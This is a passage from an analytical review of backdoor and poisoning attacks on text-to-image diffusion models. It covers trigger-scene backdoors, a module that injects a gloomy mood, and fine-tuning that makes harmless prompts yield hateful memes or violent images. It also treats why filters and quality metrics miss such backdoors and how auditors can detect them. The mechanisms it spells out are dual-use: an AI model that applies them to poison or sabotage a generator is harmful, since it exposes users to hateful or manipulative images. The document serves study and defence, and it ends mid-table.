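
A trigger that requires two exact words also fails when a user describes the same thing differently. A prompt for a physician studying a medical textbook, for example, contains neither "doctor" nor "reading". The attack by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, which appeared in February 2026 and later at the ICML machine learning conference, uses a combination of subject, action, object and place as its trigger, in any wording.

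Their explanation of why this works starts from the encoded prompt. Two prompts with the same meaning have similar encodings, and the model computes the keys $K$ in its cross-attention by multiplying the encoding by a matrix $W_K$. If the encodings of prompts $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\lVert K(y)-K(y')\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\lVert W_K\rVert$$

where the double bars measure size. The same holds for the values $V$. A backdoor in these matrices therefore affects a close paraphrase in nearly the same way as the original wording, even if the attacker never trained on the paraphrase.

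However, the inequality is about distance, and a prompt can be close to the trigger without having the same meaning. For example, "a cat chasing a butterfly" has an encoding near that of "a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden". The backdoor can therefore fire on such prompts as well as on paraphrases, which is probably why Chen, Jiang and colleagues had to add a penalty for firing on incomplete scenes.

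A scene with four fixed elements is probably even rarer in prompts than a pair of words. An attacker would benefit more from a looser idea, such as a head of state signing a document, which covers presidents, prime ministers and many different verbs. But it would also be easier to trigger by accident during testing.

The 100% success rate of this attack isn't comparable with the 80.8% for doctors. Chen, Jiang and colleagues made the trigger scene produce a different scene with several subjects chosen by the attacker, and a user would notice the substitution. The method would also allow a subtler attack, such as a target that repeats the user's scene and adds one adjective. Existing detectors identified the backdoor in only 2% to 25.8% of cases, partly because they look for particular trigger words.

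### A planted mood with no trigger word

In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, published at the CVPR computer vision conference, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that uses no trigger words. It makes pictures gloomier or more cheerful whatever the prompt. The mood may show in a frown, a slumped posture or a darker background, so there is no single object, such as a tie or top hat, to look for.

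The attack works on the encoded prompt. A language model writes neutral descriptions of people, along with a gloomier version of each, and the text encoder turns them all into vectors. The researchers then average the differences:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(b_i-n_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the encoding of a neutral description, $b_i$ is the encoding of its gloomier version, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Adding $v$ to a new prompt's encoding moves the picture towards gloom. The same shift is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, so a small extra network adjusts it:

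$$e'=e+g(e)\odot v$$

Here $e$ is the user's encoded prompt, $g(e)$ is a set of scaling factors that the small network calculates from $e$, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The diffusion model receives $e'$ instead of $e$.

The attacker inserts a module after the text encoder and leaves the model's existing weights unchanged. The attacker selects victims by who receives the module instead of by what they type. Huang and colleagues imagine a provider that gives people in developed countries more positive pictures and people in developing countries more negative ones.

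They tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 captions about people, and asked LLaVA to compare each altered picture with the original. It judged 80.2% of the altered pictures more negative, compared with 14.4% in a test without the attack. Rewriting the prompts to be negative instead raised the share to 89.1%, but those pictures were less like the originals, scoring 0.74 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.88 for the attack.

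The 14.4% baseline is probably too low. The paper gives a similarity of exactly 1 for the unaltered pairs, which suggests that LLaVA was comparing identical pictures, whereas any two different pictures of the same scene will vary a little in mood. The 12.8% of altered pictures that LLaVA judged more positive allow a rough correction for this variation. If the attack had changed the mood at random, the negative and positive shares would both have been about 46.5%. Against this stricter baseline, the attack still adds about 34 points to the negative share, roughly half the 66 implied by the paper's baseline.

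Huang and colleagues also showed 24 people 20 pairs of pictures each. Asked which picture was more likely to contain a planted bias, participants chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and were unsure the rest of the time. Asked which was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. People could therefore perceive the mood without recognising it as tampering, which would suit a propagandist. The 67.3% measures how participants compared two pictures, not how they felt, although the researchers describe it as the probability that participants experienced negative emotions. An ordinary user would have no second picture for comparison.

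The module learned from pictures of people but also worked on natural scenes, where the share that LLaVA judged more negative rose from 8.1% to 89.2%. Among newer generators, the share reached 91.2% on MUSE, which is not a diffusion model, but only about 65% on FLUX, where another 34.4% of the pictures became more positive. Two existing methods for removing bias barely reduced the effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, to 78.2% and 79.6%, and the second also made pictures match their prompts much less closely.

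The paper also shows pictures with planted cultural and religious biases, which are closer to political influence than a gloomy mood is, but it gives no success rates for them. Its claim that *Backdooring Bias* can plant only fixed visual features seems too strong, since Naseh and colleagues show a sad student generated from a prompt containing "student" and "reading", though they don't report how often this happened.

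### Was the bias planted or learned by accident?

An auditor can't assume that a skewed result comes from a backdoor, because clean models also have strong biases that nobody planted. Bloomberg's 2023 analysis found women in only 7% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of doctors, although 39% of doctors in the United States are women, according to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*. Huang and colleagues report that, in the same analysis, more than 80% of pictures related to detainees showed dark-skinned people, who make up less than half of the US prison population.

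An auditor can compare most backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion with the original, because it is public. The comparison separates stereotypes the original already had from changes introduced later. If a model gives its images a certain mood without a trigger, this may be the only practical test, because there are no special words to look for.

An auditor without a clean copy could check whether two words have an effect together that they don't have separately. A simple measure is

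$$X=p_{12}-p_1-p_2+p_0$$

where $p_{12}$ is how often the feature appears with both words, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates with each word alone, and $p_0$ is the rate with neither. If each word simply adds its own contribution, $X$ is zero. Applied to Naseh and colleagues' figures, the formula gives between −20 and 3 points for the clean models. For five of the six backdoors it gives between 10 and 45 points. The exception is the female professor, at −22, because that backdoor leaks so much that the two words hardly need each other.

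This test requires the auditor to know which words and which feature to examine. Ordinary word pairs can also have a joint effect. For example, "bat" may produce an animal and "baseball" a ball, but together they produce a wooden club. A high value is therefore only a reason to look further, and six examples are too few to set a threshold. Naseh and colleagues tried a different test that used a program to sort the models' internal image data into two groups. With the doctor backdoor, 70% of the prompts containing both words fell into one group, compared with 59% in the clean model. This test also assumes that the defender already knows the trigger words.

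Comparing a model's images with the original training data can mislead an auditor. In LAION-400M, only 58 of the 1,873 pictures (about 3%) with "Chinese" and "eating" in their captions show an old Chinese person, but the clean Stable Diffusion XL drew an old person in 43.9% of images for such prompts. The researchers may have counted the two sets differently, and the model also learned from other pictures, but an auditor who took 3% as normal would have wrongly concluded that the model had a backdoor.

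Even a proven difference from the original model doesn't establish intent. Someone who fine-tunes a model on photographs from one hospital may end up with doctors who all look like its staff. The fine-tuning data is better evidence, if the auditor can get it. An accidental skew would normally affect all the pictures of doctors. A careful attacker who uses a word pair has to include hundreds of pictures of doctors reading that show the planted feature, along with hundreds of other doctors and other readers without it. That pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. If the attacker leaves out the other doctors and readers to avoid suspicion, the backdoor will also activate on prompts containing only one of the two words.

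## Violent, sexual or hateful images from harmless prompts

When a backdoored generator responds to a request for a cat with a violent picture, the user can immediately see that something is wrong. The attacker must therefore benefit from something other than the user keeping the picture.

### Who gains from a harmful picture

One aim of such an attack is to distress the person who typed the prompt. The attacker might be a harasser, or an extremist group that wants members of a community to see hateful images while they use an ordinary tool. Anyone can make a hateful picture with a clean open model, but they then have to get it in front of their victims, whereas a backdoored generator shows it to the victims in response to their own harmless prompts. However, posting pictures on social media is much easier than getting people to adopt an altered generator, so the backdoor is a roundabout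 method for a harasser who only wants as many people as possible to see the picture.

Other attackers want to discredit the company that runs the generator. They might be competitors, extortionists or contractors with a grudge. A clean model is of little use to them because the picture has to come from the company's own service. A forged screenshot might fool people briefly, but journalists can reproduce a backdoor's output by typing the harmless prompt themselves. Because the prompt is harmless, the company also can't blame the user for getting around its rules. These attackers want people to discover the harmful images, but only after the launch.

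A backdoor could also let people who know the trigger make prohibited pictures, as in Zhai and colleagues' example of sexual images from an innocent-looking prompt. Everyone else, including anyone who inspects the model, would see a normal generator. A clean open model would usually work just as well for people who want such pictures, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer chooses its filters. The backdoor mainly helps those who depend on a hosted service, or who want their model and prompts to look innocent.

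All of this is reasoning about motives, because the experiments measure only what the generators draw.

### Hateful memes in reply to "a photo of a cat"

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, altered Stable Diffusion 2 so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" produced hateful memes. They assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning, either as the model's publisher or as an outside firm that a company hired to train it. A company that deploys the model exposes its users to the images and risks its reputation. The study is therefore mainly about the first two payoffs. The researchers mention the third only briefly, when they say that a far-right user could type an ordinary word to get an image with a contested meaning.

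Wu and colleagues chose four memes. One is antisemitic, and they don't say which groups the other three target. They preferred memes to gore because a meme's meaning depends on the viewer. Members of the targeted group may recognise an insult that a filter or another viewer would miss. An attacker would ideally choose a prompt that members of the group are especially likely to type. To reduce the risk of misuse, the researchers avoided such pairings and used "cat" and "dog" instead.

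The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 poisoned pictures. With 20 pictures, the generated images closely resembled the intended meme in all four cases. Five were enough for the antisemitic meme, but not for all of the others.

These numbers are much smaller than the 400 poisoned pictures that Naseh and colleagues used for each word pair. But in this basic version of the attack, the poisoned pictures made up the whole fine-tuning set, so no ordinary pictures of cats competed with them. The result shows that an attacker who controls the training needs very few pictures, but not that five pictures on the web could do the same to a model trained on billions.

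### A similarity score instead of a success rate

Wu and colleagues did not count how many images showed the meme. They generated 100 images for each prompt and calculated how similar these were to the meme on average:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos(u_k,v)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $u_k$ is the vector that BLIP computes for image $k$, and $v$ is BLIP's vector for the original meme. The score for the antisemitic meme was 77.3% with five poisoned pictures and reached 81.3% with more. Another meme scored 52.9% with five poisoned pictures.

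A similarity of 81% doesn't mean that 81% of the images showed the meme, and the paper sets no score above which an image counts as hateful. When the researchers used the same kind of score to compare a clean model's pictures of cats with its pictures of trucks, the result was 60.5%. Photographs of cats may have less in common with a cartoon meme than with pictures of trucks, but a score of 50% or 60% is still weak evidence by itself that an image resembles the meme.

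The example images are better evidence that the attack worked. Wu and colleagues picked them at random from each set of a hundred, and they resemble the memes more as the number of poisoned pictures grows. However, no people took part in the evaluation, and the researchers acknowledge that automatic measures can't fully capture whether members of the targeted groups would find the images disturbing.

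The effect did not depend on the exact wording or on one version of the model. Replacing "photo" with "image" or "picture" left the score between 80% and 82%, and the score was 82.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 79.7% on 2.1. These models are old, but *Awakening the Hydra* reports that its own backdoor attack remained effective on the newer Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, according to both human viewers and CLIP.

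Wu and colleagues also made the cat prompt produce sexual images of women, but they show only examples and give no rate. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had filtered sexual pictures out of its training data, so the examples suggest that fine-tuning can undo the effect of that filtering. This slightly strengthens the case for the third payoff, since a clean copy of a model trained on filtered data might draw the prohibited content badly. But people who want that content can also fine-tune a model openly for their own use, without a trigger.

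### From cats to dogs and trucks

The basic attack did not stay hidden. A model poisoned to produce the antisemitic meme for "cat" also produced images resembling it for "dog", "airplane" and "truck". Wu and colleagues call these side effects. They are a broader problem than leakage from part of a trigger, because they occur even with prompts such as "truck" that share no words with "cat".

To explain the spread, the researchers measured how closely a clean model's images for other prompts resembled its images for "cat". The closer the resemblance, the more the meme affected the prompt. Dogs were the most similar to cats of the other subjects tested, and the worst affected. Trucks were the least similar, but their score of 60.5% was still enough for the meme to affect them.

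The damage also appeared in a routine quality test. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much generated images differ statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. On 2,000 everyday prompts, the clean model scored 40.4. After training on 20 pictures of the antisemitic meme, it scored 91.9. In one case, 50 poisoned pictures raised the score to 160.3. A company that ran this test before launch would probably reject the model, even if no one had tested a prompt about cats.

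Wu and colleagues found that adding one ordinary picture of a dog to the fine-tuning set removed most of the side effects. The model drew dogs again, and the example images of airplanes and trucks also returned to normal. The FID fell to 49.4 for the antisemitic meme and to between 40.4 and 42.6 for the others. When they instead added ten pictures of a cartoon car, a less similar subject, requests for dogs still produced the meme. This supports their explanation that the effect spreads between similar subjects.

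The correction weakened the attack a little, lowering the average similarity to the antisemitic meme by 10.9 points for dogs and 5.4 points for cats. These figures also show how coarse the score is. Dogs scored about 80% in the test with the cartoon car. If they started near that level here, they ended near 70%, although the examples show ordinary dogs. Either some of the other images still resembled the meme, or ordinary dogs score about 70% against it, in which case only about ten points separate a successful attack from a failed one.

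An attacker needs fewer poisoned pictures if the subject of the prompt already looks like the meme. In one test with five pictures, choosing such a subject raised the similarity from 49.3% to 84.9%. But the attacker then has to choose the prompt for its fit with the meme, not for how likely the intended victims are to type it. That is a serious drawback for harassment, though less so for embarrassing a company. All the tests used prompts about a single subject, whereas real prompts often combine several.

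### Imagined scenarios and measured targets

Other researchers warn that backdoors could produce sexual, violent or political images, but test them with harmless ones. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes users who download a model and unexpectedly get erotic or politically sensitive pictures. Its measurements used a backpack, a can, a clock, a bowl and a dog.

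Their attack misuses personalization, a quick form of fine-tuning that teaches a model a new name for one particular thing, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. An attacker can pair the name with photographs of something else. The researchers tried two existing methods. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's vocabulary and leaves the diffusion model unchanged, while DreamBooth changes the diffusion model and uses the existing vocabulary.

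With Textual Inversion, the planted object appeared in 99% to 100% of images, and ordinary prompts worked as before. With DreamBooth, it appeared in 44% to 100% of images, and ordinary prompts worked so badly that users would soon notice a problem. When the researchers asked the altered models for a backpack without using the trigger, CLIP recognised one in only 9% of images on average, compared with 98% for the clean model.

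The near-perfect success rates don't measure whether the attack can produce a particular person or object, the ability that matters most for political harm. Huang and colleagues say their method can do this, and argue that a picture of a particular politician is more controversial than a picture of an unspecified person. But CLIP only had to decide whether an image was closer to, for example, a car or a dog, so any dog would count as a success, whether or not it was the one in the attacker's photographs. The example images do show the specific objects, so the claim is plausible.

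The rates also come from triggers that contain a made-up word, so they apply more to people who know the trigger than to unwitting victims. The researchers show examples with a trigger phrase of two ordinary words, which would suit the scenario in their introduction, but give no success rates for it.

*Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* mentions explicit and violent pictures as possible targets, and describes an educational tool that shows violent content to children. The researchers measured the attack with three kinds of harmless target: a chessboard, a plain yellow image, and composite pictures of the typical features of fruit, vehicles or mammals. The results are averages over three prompts, with ten images per prompt.

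| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chessboard | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| Plain yellow | 63% | 53% | 57% |

The success rate above 90% given in the abstract holds for the composites but not for the plain image. The researchers suggest that detailed pictures are easier to plant because the model has already learned similar features. A violent photograph is detailed, so it would probably behave more like the composites than the yellow square. This is an inference from harmless pictures, but it agrees with the 98% that Jiang and colleagues measured for bloody images with the trigger "dog".

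The test for success was lenient. An image counted if CLIP scored it as more similar to the target than to a clean model's picture for the ordinary prompt, even if it didn't look much like the target. Five people also rated the images, but they gave higher marks to images less related to the prompt, so a badly damaged model could score well without producing anything shocking.

The paper's results also suggest that people would soon notice a harmful version. For the composites, an everyday trigger word such as "cat" was enough by itself in most cases. If the target image were violent, many people who asked for a cat would see it.

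### Why people notice this backdoor first

A user who asks for a cat and gets something else can see the mismatch at once and repeat the prompt to check, without comparing hundreds of images.

Hateful memes are a partial exception because, as Wu and colleagues point out, people outside the targeted group may at first think the picture is harmless. With only a few poisoned pictures, some of the images also contained real cats, or cats with a few features of the meme. With 50 poisoned pictures, the cat had almost disappeared, so even a tester who didn't understand the meme would see that the model had failed to draw a cat. An attacker could avoid the contradiction by blending a hateful symbol into normal scenes, as Jang and colleagues did with logos, but none of these three studies tested that.

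The number of people who see a harmful picture before the company hears about it depends on how often viewers complain. If the backdoor fires every time and one viewer in 50 reports it, an average of 50 people will see a harmful picture up to and including the first to complain. That may take minutes if the trigger is a common word on a busy service, but there may never be a complaint if the trigger is a rare string known only to a few insiders who want the pictures. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home may have nobody to complain to.

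If the attacker's aim is harassment, early discovery limits the number of victims but doesn't undo the harm to those who have already seen the image. An attacker who wants to discredit a company may need only one widely shared example. Discovery most hurts people who use the trigger to get such images for themselves, because they lose their source as soon as the company withdraws the model.

### How well output filters work

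Many services check prompts, images or both. A prompt filter can't detect this attack, because the prompt is harmless. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), for example, includes a filter that looks for listed words in each of 14 risk categories, with 20 words for bloody content. Such a filter would find no listed words in a request for a photo of a cat, so only a check of the image can catch the result.

*InGuard* (2026) explains that Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter flags sexual content, while other common classifiers cover nudity or a broader range of inappropriate images. Developers may have to test or adapt a filter separately for gore, and they may also need to adapt one trained on photographs to work on generated images. Most filters check the finished image, but some newer methods check it during generation and stop early if it looks unsafe.

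*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that widely used classifiers, which rely on fixed categories, also miss categories such as propaganda and self-harm. The researchers instead used an AI model that can interpret pictures to check each image against ten categories, including hate, violence and political misinformation. A broader check like this seems better suited to a backdoor whose target the company can't know in advance.

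Recent tests found large differences in the accuracy of automatic filters. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Three filters agreed with these labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. The errors include both harmful images that a filter missed and safe ones that it flagged, so the error rates don't directly give the share of a backdoor's images that would get through.

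Filters also disagree with one another, partly because they look for different things. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), three classifiers gave images from the same set of prompts average unsafe scores of about 31%, 12% and 36%. A company therefore can't learn much about how well it is protected just from knowing that it has a filter.

Hateful memes are probably the hardest category to detect. Wu and colleagues cite a classifier that was more than 90% accurate at detecting unsafe images across five categories, including hateful content, but only 44.2% accurate on hateful memes. Another common checker rated one of their four memes as safe. They recommend comparing generated images with a set of known memes and updating the set as new ones appear. This would help against familiar symbols but would miss new ones until they are added.

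A filter that blocks most of the harmful images protects users, but it can also delay the first complaint. In the earlier example, one viewer in 50 reports the picture, so an average of 50 people see it by the time of the first complaint, with or without a filter. If the filter blocks 90% of the images, about 500 people have to type the trigger before that happens, instead of 50. A company that waits for complaints therefore takes longer to find the backdoor.

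The company can do much better by examining what its filter blocks. The first ten people to type the trigger would produce about nine blocked images, all from harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a cat. A clean model should rarely produce blocked images from harmless prompts, so a cluster of them is a strong reason to test the model with the words those prompts share. The company could then stop the backdoor before most of those 50 people saw a harmful image.

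## What the reported success rates mean and which can be compared

Ranking these backdoors by their reported success rates would give a misleading picture of which ones to worry about most, because each research team chose its own prompts, judge and definition of success. The table lists those choices for the main experiments.

| Study | Goal | Trigger | Model | Test prompts | Images | Judge | Clean rate | Success rate |
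|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | White doctor | "doctor" | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Number not given | 100 | GPT-4o | Not measured | 97% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Violent scene | "dog" | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Number not given | 100 | GPT-4o | Not measured | 98% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tesla logo | "electric car" | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Number not given | 100 | GPT-4o | Not measured | 94% |
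| Vice and colleagues | Food and drink brands | "burger", "coffee", "drink" | Stable Diffusion, altered text encoder | COCO captions | Part of about 21,000 | CLIP classifier | About 14% | 88% |
| Vice and colleagues | The same | The same | The same | The same | The same images | BLIP captions | Not given | 39% |
| *Silent Branding Attack* | Invented logo, 25% of training pictures altered | None | Stable Diffusion XL | Unseen prompts | 100 for each of eight logos | Logo detector | Not given, probably near zero | 10.5% |
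| Naseh and colleagues | Dark-skinned doctor | "doctor" with "reading" | Stable Diffusion 2 | 300 | 6,000 | LLaVA | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Naseh and colleagues | Bald president in a red tie | "president" with "writing" | Stable Diffusion XL | 300 | 6,000 | LLaVA | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Hateful meme | "cat" | Stable Diffusion 2 | One | 100 | BLIP similarity | Not applicable | None (average similarity up to 81%) |

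### Rates that look comparable but aren't

The two rows for the food and drink brands describe the same images, scored by different judges. Changing the judge moved the success rate by 49 points, so a gap of 20 or 30 points between two papers may not reflect any difference between the attacks.

The choice of prompts can affect a success rate as much as the choice of judge. The dark-skinned doctor appeared in 100% of images from a single short prompt, but in 80.8% across 300 varied prompts. Jiang and colleagues report 97% for the white doctor but don't say how many prompts they used, so we can't tell which of the other two figures to compare with theirs.

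"Varied prompts" can mean several things. Naseh and colleagues sensibly used equal numbers of short, medium and long prompts, but GPT-4 wrote them all, as well as the prompts used to generate the poisoned pictures. The test prompts may therefore resemble the training captions more than a real user's prompts would. In the Midjourney test in *Silent Branding Attack*, many prompts are garbled, such as "There is a pizza sitting on a player out to sea", and it is hard to guess whether such scenes give a logo more or fewer places to appear.

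The 81% for the hateful meme is an average similarity, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of success rates. Vice and colleagues mixed measures like these in a 2023 table, which compared their 87% for rare triggers with a pixel error from one paper, a CLIP score from another and success rates from two more. One of those success rates came from models trained on small pictures of objects and on celebrity faces. They presented the table partly to show why standard measures are needed.

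Comparisons within a paper are safer. The three attacks on Stable Diffusion in *BAGM* share a generator, a set of triggers and both judges, so the text encoder does seem to be the most effective place to attack that generator. The results for different shares of altered pictures in *Silent Branding Attack* are comparable for the same reason. The 97%, 98% and 94% for Jiang and colleagues' three goals also come from one paper, but they are harder to compare because the questions differ and the clean rates almost certainly differ too.

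### Gain and control

Lift measures what the attacker gains. It says less about how firmly the attacker controls the model, since a feature that already appears in 70% of images leaves only 30 points to win. Another quantity separates the two:

$$k=\frac{s-c}{100-c}$$

Here $s$ is the success rate and $c$ is the clean rate, both in percent. If the backdoor never removes the feature from an image that would have had it anyway, $k$ is the share of the other images to which the backdoor added the feature. The value of $k$ is 77% for the dark-skinned doctor, 86% for the brands when measured with the classifier, and 44% for the old Chinese person.

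This helps with the white doctor, whose clean rate is unknown. The three rough estimates of that rate give lifts from 27 points to more than 52, but they all give a $k$ between 90% and about 95%, so the attacker's control was strong whichever estimate is right. The formula becomes unreliable when the clean rate is very high. At a clean rate of 90%, a judge that wrongly rejected two images in a hundred would lower the calculated $k$ from 70% to 50%.

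### How each kind of judge goes wrong

A classifier gives an unfamiliar image the nearest label on its list, as the CLIP classifier probably did with some unbranded burgers. A classifier can also be accurate on one kind of image and unreliable on another. Jiang and colleagues trained one to recognise Van Gogh's style, using images that a clean model made when the prompt named the style. Its 98% accuracy applies to those images, and the style could look different in a backdoored model's images.

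Captioning models tend to omit details. Vice and colleagues captioned images with BLIP, choosing the most likely word at each position, which favours "a cup of coffee" over the name of a coffee chain unless the logo dominates the picture. BLIP had also been trained on COCO, whose captions mostly describe ordinary objects and activities. When a caption does include a brand name, the logo is probably prominent, so counting these captions gives a conservative estimate of how many images show the brand.

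Raising a logo detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more logos. *Silent Branding Attack* used the same kind of detector to select training pictures with recognisable logos and to find logos in the results. Versions of the logo that the detector recognises poorly were therefore less likely to enter the training set, and the detector would also have missed them in the results.

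Vision-language models such as LLaVA and GPT-4o can answer almost any question about a picture, so the measured success rate depends on how the question is worded. To check for the old Chinese person, Naseh and colleagues asked LLaVA whether the person looked old, without defining "old". Checking for the bald president in a red tie took two questions, one about the hair and another about the tie. If an image had to pass both, and LLaVA recognised each feature 95% of the time, it would recognise only about 90% of the successes, assuming that its mistakes were unrelated. The paper lists no question for the yellow wall. OpenAI can also change or withdraw GPT-4o, after which nobody can repeat the measurement exactly.

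People make mistakes too, and the instructions affect how many. In the silent logo study's check of its logo detector, participants were told to find a logo or symbol hidden in each image, then asked whether they saw one. This strongly encourages people to say yes, so the 85% agreement with the detector may be too high. When participants were asked whether training pictures were suitable for use, they flagged at most 1.5% as manipulated. The two tests used different pictures, but the difference in results is too large to ignore.

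### Checking LLaVA against people

Naseh and colleagues had LLaVA and human judges assess the same 500 images for the racial backdoor, and did the same for Einstein's top hat. LLaVA and the humans agreed on 97.6% of the race images and 90.4% of the top hat images. The paper also gives the share of images that each judge accepted, so if we take the human answers as correct, we can calculate how many images LLaVA wrongly accepted and how many it wrongly rejected.

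| | Dark-skinned person | Top hat |
|---|---|---|
| Humans answered yes | 89.0% | 73.4% |
| LLaVA answered yes | 87.4% | 73.4% |
| Agreement | 97.6% | 90.4% |
| Images LLaVA missed | 10 | 24 |
| LLaVA's false alarms | 2 | 24 |

The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because most of the images showed the planted feature. A judge that always answered yes would have agreed with the humans on 89% of the race images. For the top hat, LLaVA and the humans disagreed about 48 images, but they found the hat in the same share of images overall because LLaVA had as many false alarms as misses.

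They wouldn't cancel at a different success rate. LLaVA missed 6.5% of the top hats that people saw, and it reported a top hat in 18% of the images where people saw none. If $q$ is the share of images that a judge accepts, $m$ its miss rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the corrected share is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

On the varied prompts, LLaVA found a top hat in 47.4% of images. Correcting for the error rates from the check lowers this to about 39%. The figure for the dark-skinned doctor hardly changes, from 80.8% to 82%. These corrections assume that LLaVA made errors at the same rates on both sets of images, which may not be true, and the 18% comes from only 133 images.

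Subtracting the clean rate doesn't remove this problem either. LLaVA found a top hat in only 6.9% of the clean model's images, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 6.9%. But the backdoored model may have drawn more hats of other kinds, or shapes that were almost top hats, and LLaVA may have counted some of them. A judge can therefore produce more false positives on the backdoored model's images than on the clean model's, which inflates the apparent lift.

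Unlike the 85% for the logo detector, LLaVA's 97.6% covers all the images, including those that the judge rejected.

### Why CLIP score and FID don't reveal the planted feature

Many papers support the claim that a backdoor is hard to notice with two standard quality measures. One is the CLIP score, which Jiang and colleagues define as

$$\text{CLIP score}=\max\big(100\cos(u,w),\,0\big)$$

where $u$ is CLIP's vector for the image and $w$ is its vector for the prompt.

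The prompt "a doctor reading a book" doesn't specify skin colour, so pictures of a dark-skinned and a light-skinned doctor can match it equally well. In the experiment with that pair of words, the share of dark-skinned doctors rose by 62.6 points, while the average CLIP score fell by only 0.1. A small logo on a bag also leaves most of the picture as the prompt described it. The CLIP score is much better at detecting an attack that replaces a dog with a cat, because the image then contradicts the prompt.

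Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. On ordinary prompts, Jiang and colleagues measured a score of 26.9 for clean Stable Diffusion, while Naseh and colleagues measured about 22 using different versions of the model and different prompts.

For the other measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an image-recognition network turns every generated and real picture into a vector, and the formula compares the averages and the spread of the two sets:

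$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average vectors of the real and generated images. The matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the vectors in each set vary, and $\text{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

Averaging hides changes that affect few images. Suppose a backdoor moves the vectors of affected images by a distance $D$, and a share $h$ of the test images is affected. The average vector then moves by at most $hD$, which adds at most $h^2D^2$ to the squared distance between the two averages if they were equal before. If one image in a thousand is affected and $D^2$ is 100, the addition is at most 0.0001. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, planting a backdoor raised the FID on ordinary prompts by between 0.6 and 1.1, so a change of 0.0001 would be too small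 to notice.

Researchers usually make the problem worse by calculating both measures on prompts without the trigger, which can't show how a backdoor changes triggered images. Such tests are a reasonable way to check whether fine-tuning damaged the model, and they revealed damage in the crude version of the hateful-meme attack, whose FID more than doubled. Even an FID calculated only on triggered prompts would show just that the images were unusual in some way, without identifying a skin colour or a logo. The reference photographs can also be biased. If most of the real doctors in them are white, a backdoor that makes more of the generated doctors white could even improve the FID.

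### What a confidence interval covers

With only 100 images for each goal, Jiang and colleagues' success rates are partly a matter of luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this, and it works better than the simplest formula when a rate is close to 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of images, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

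| Goal | Successes in 100 images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White doctor | 97 | About 92% to 99% |
| Violent scene | 98 | About 93% to 99% |
| Tesla logo | 94 | About 88% to 97% |

The intervals overlap heavily, so the figures give no good reason to think that violence is easier to plant than a logo. Still, 100 images were enough to establish that all three rates are high, at least for the prompts tested.

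The interval covers random variation between images generated from the same mixture of prompts, but not the choice of prompts. For the dark-skinned doctor, a thousand successes in a thousand images from one prompt give an interval of 99.6% to 100%, which is about 19 points too high for varied prompts.

Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of images from separate prompts. A common approximation for the effective number of images is

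$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

where $b$ is the number of images per prompt and $\rho$ measures how strongly images from one prompt agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If Jiang and colleagues' 100 images came from ten prompts, with ten images each, and $\rho$ were 0.3, the effective number would be about 27. The interval for the white doctor would then run from about 83% to nearly 100%. Both the ten prompts and the 0.3 are assumptions, since the paper gives neither figure.

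### From rates to numbers of images

An advertiser or propagandist cares about how many additional images show the planted feature:

$$\text{extra images}=N\times f\times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of images the model makes, $f$ is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and $L$ is the lift as a fraction.

If 0.1% of the prompts for a million images contain both "doctor" and "reading", the backdoor adds 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.626, or about 630, dark-skinned doctors. One word alone raised the rate by about 19 points on average, so if another 1% of the prompts contain exactly one of the two words, leakage adds about 1,900 images, three times as many as the intended trigger. Leakage adds more images than the intended trigger whenever single-word prompts are more than about 3.3 times as common as prompts with both words.

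The assumed 0.1% may be far too high. If the pair were as rare in prompts as in LAION-400M's captions, it would add only about one image in a million. The two increases are also based on different kinds of test prompts, because real users wrote some of the single-word prompts but none of those with both words.

The same calculation puts the other attacks on a common scale. All the frequencies below are assumptions, except for the attack without a trigger.

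| Planted feature | Success rate | Share of prompts | Lift | Extra images per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
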